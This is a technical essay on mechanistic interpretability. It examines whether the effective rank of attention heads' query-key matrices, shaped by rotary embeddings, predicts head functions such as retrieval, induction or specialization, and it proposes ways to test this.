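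Yang and colleagues' comparison of measures casts doubt on their conclusion that a few dominant matching directions drive retrieval. Choosing heads in Llama 3.1 8B by stable rank, which depends heavily on the strongest direction, gave a score of 32.46, barely better than random choice. So one dominant direction is a poor sign of retrieval, as we would expect if streaming heads use such a direction to find the first token. Choosing heads by the overall size of $W_{QK}$ gave 40.05, so some of the information in the spectrum may reflect how much training strengthened a head.

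The method also ranks heads only relative to others in the same layer, so a head in the lower half can still have dozens of strong directions, enough to match arbitrary tokens. It labels half of every layer as retrieval heads, whereas *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored heads by their behavior in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and found relatively few strong retrieval heads, almost all in the second half of the layers. The LongBench results show that the high-rank half is easier to restrict, but most heads in the low-rank half may not be retrieval heads.

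### A possible explanation from rotary positions

Rotary position embeddings could explain why retrieval heads have a lower effective rank even though their function isn't simple. A head that matches content at any distance has to avoid the fast rotary pairs, because they would change its logits from one token to the next. With the original frequencies and $d_h = 128$, only 19 of the 64 pairs turn by less than a quarter circle over 1,000 tokens. Those pairs provide 38 directions, which is enough for matching but far fewer than 128. Streaming heads don't need to avoid the fast pairs. Slower rotations, which some models use, leave more pairs available to retrieval heads.

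Induction heads do seem to depend little on rotation. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much rotation changes the query-key product:

$$\rho = \text{average over } D \text{ of } \frac{\|W_Q^\top (R_D - I) W_K\|^2}{\|W_Q^\top W_K\|^2},$$

where the distances are powers of two up to the model's context length. Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly each head continued repeated sequences of random tokens. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74, so stronger induction heads tended to have a lower $\rho$. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the ten strongest induction heads were all in the lowest 7 percent. In Mistral-7B they were spread over the lowest 30 percent, so a low $\rho$ is far from enough to identify one.

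But $\rho$ is not a measure of rank. For the rank-one positional head derived earlier, it equals the average of

$$\left(\frac{q^\top R_D k - q^\top k}{q^\top k}\right)^2,$$

which can be close to zero or arbitrarily large depending on $q$ and $k$. To test the explanation, one could check whether low-$\rho$ heads also have a low effective rank, and whether their strength is in the slow pairs.

### Sorting heads by the shape of their spectra

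Another approach is to group heads by their spectra first and look for functions afterwards. One interpretability researcher did the grouping for query-key products in the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families, including Llama 3.1 405B. The researcher divided each head's squared singular values by their average, made a 24-bin histogram of the results, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the histograms into six classes.

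The average histogram of each class closely followed a gamma distribution, whose shape depends on one number, $\alpha$. With the average fixed at 1, the variance is $1/\alpha$, so the participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{d_h}{1 + 1/\alpha}.$$

A class with $\alpha = 1$ therefore has a participation ratio of half the head dimension. A random head with $d_h = 128$ and $d_{model} = 4096$ has a variance of $1/16$, which corresponds to $\alpha = 16$. The classes thus mostly describe how concentrated a spectrum is. They may not be natural types, because the researcher chose six classes and 24 bins to make the plots clear.

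The researcher suggested that classes with low $\alpha$ might contain heads that directly affect the output, and classes with high $\alpha$ might contain heads that gather information at certain positions, or the reverse. The researcher tested neither idea. The spectra also vary with depth. In Mistral-7B, their average spread falls almost steadily from the early layers to the late ones. A class could therefore reflect its heads' depth more than their function.

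### Does low rank mark specialization?

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* links low rank to specialization when it interprets the spectra of larger models. The derivations suggest instead that the rank a function needs depends on how many distinctions it has to make. Copy suppression is one operation, but it has to distinguish almost every token in the vocabulary. A head that only signals whether a token is a duplicate makes a single distinction on the output side, even if many other parts of the model use the signal.

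Low rank can also mean that a head is mostly inactive. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes attention sinks as a place for inactive heads to direct their attention, which keeps noise out of the residual stream. One strong query-key direction could keep a head inactive on most texts, and we could then infer little from the head's low effective rank about what it does when active.

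The same paper suggests that most heads are not specialized. It sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into operations, such as attending to the previous token, using 102,400 query positions. Excluding attention to sinks, the median head's most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention.

Which directions a head uses may indicate its function better than how many it uses. The projection-kernel paper compared the spaces that different heads' weights span in GPT-2 small. On average, these spaces overlapped more for pairs of heads with the same function than for other pairs about 81 percent of the time.

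A proper test of the claim needs spectra of both products for heads with known functions, along with a random baseline. The projection-kernel paper already lists 36 suitable heads in GPT-2 small, 44 in BLOOM-560M and 41 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. All three models have a head dimension of 64, but each encodes positions differently, so the comparison could also test the predictions for previous-token heads. The test should compare each labeled head with unlabeled heads in the same layer, because GPT-2's most extreme query-key spectra are concentrated in its earliest layers.

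A link between low rank and specialization can be tested in Mistral-7B without any labels. Lee computed the query-key spectra of its 1,024 heads, and *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* measured the share of each head's attention that goes to its most common operation. If low rank marks specialization, that share should be highest in the heads with the lowest effective rank.
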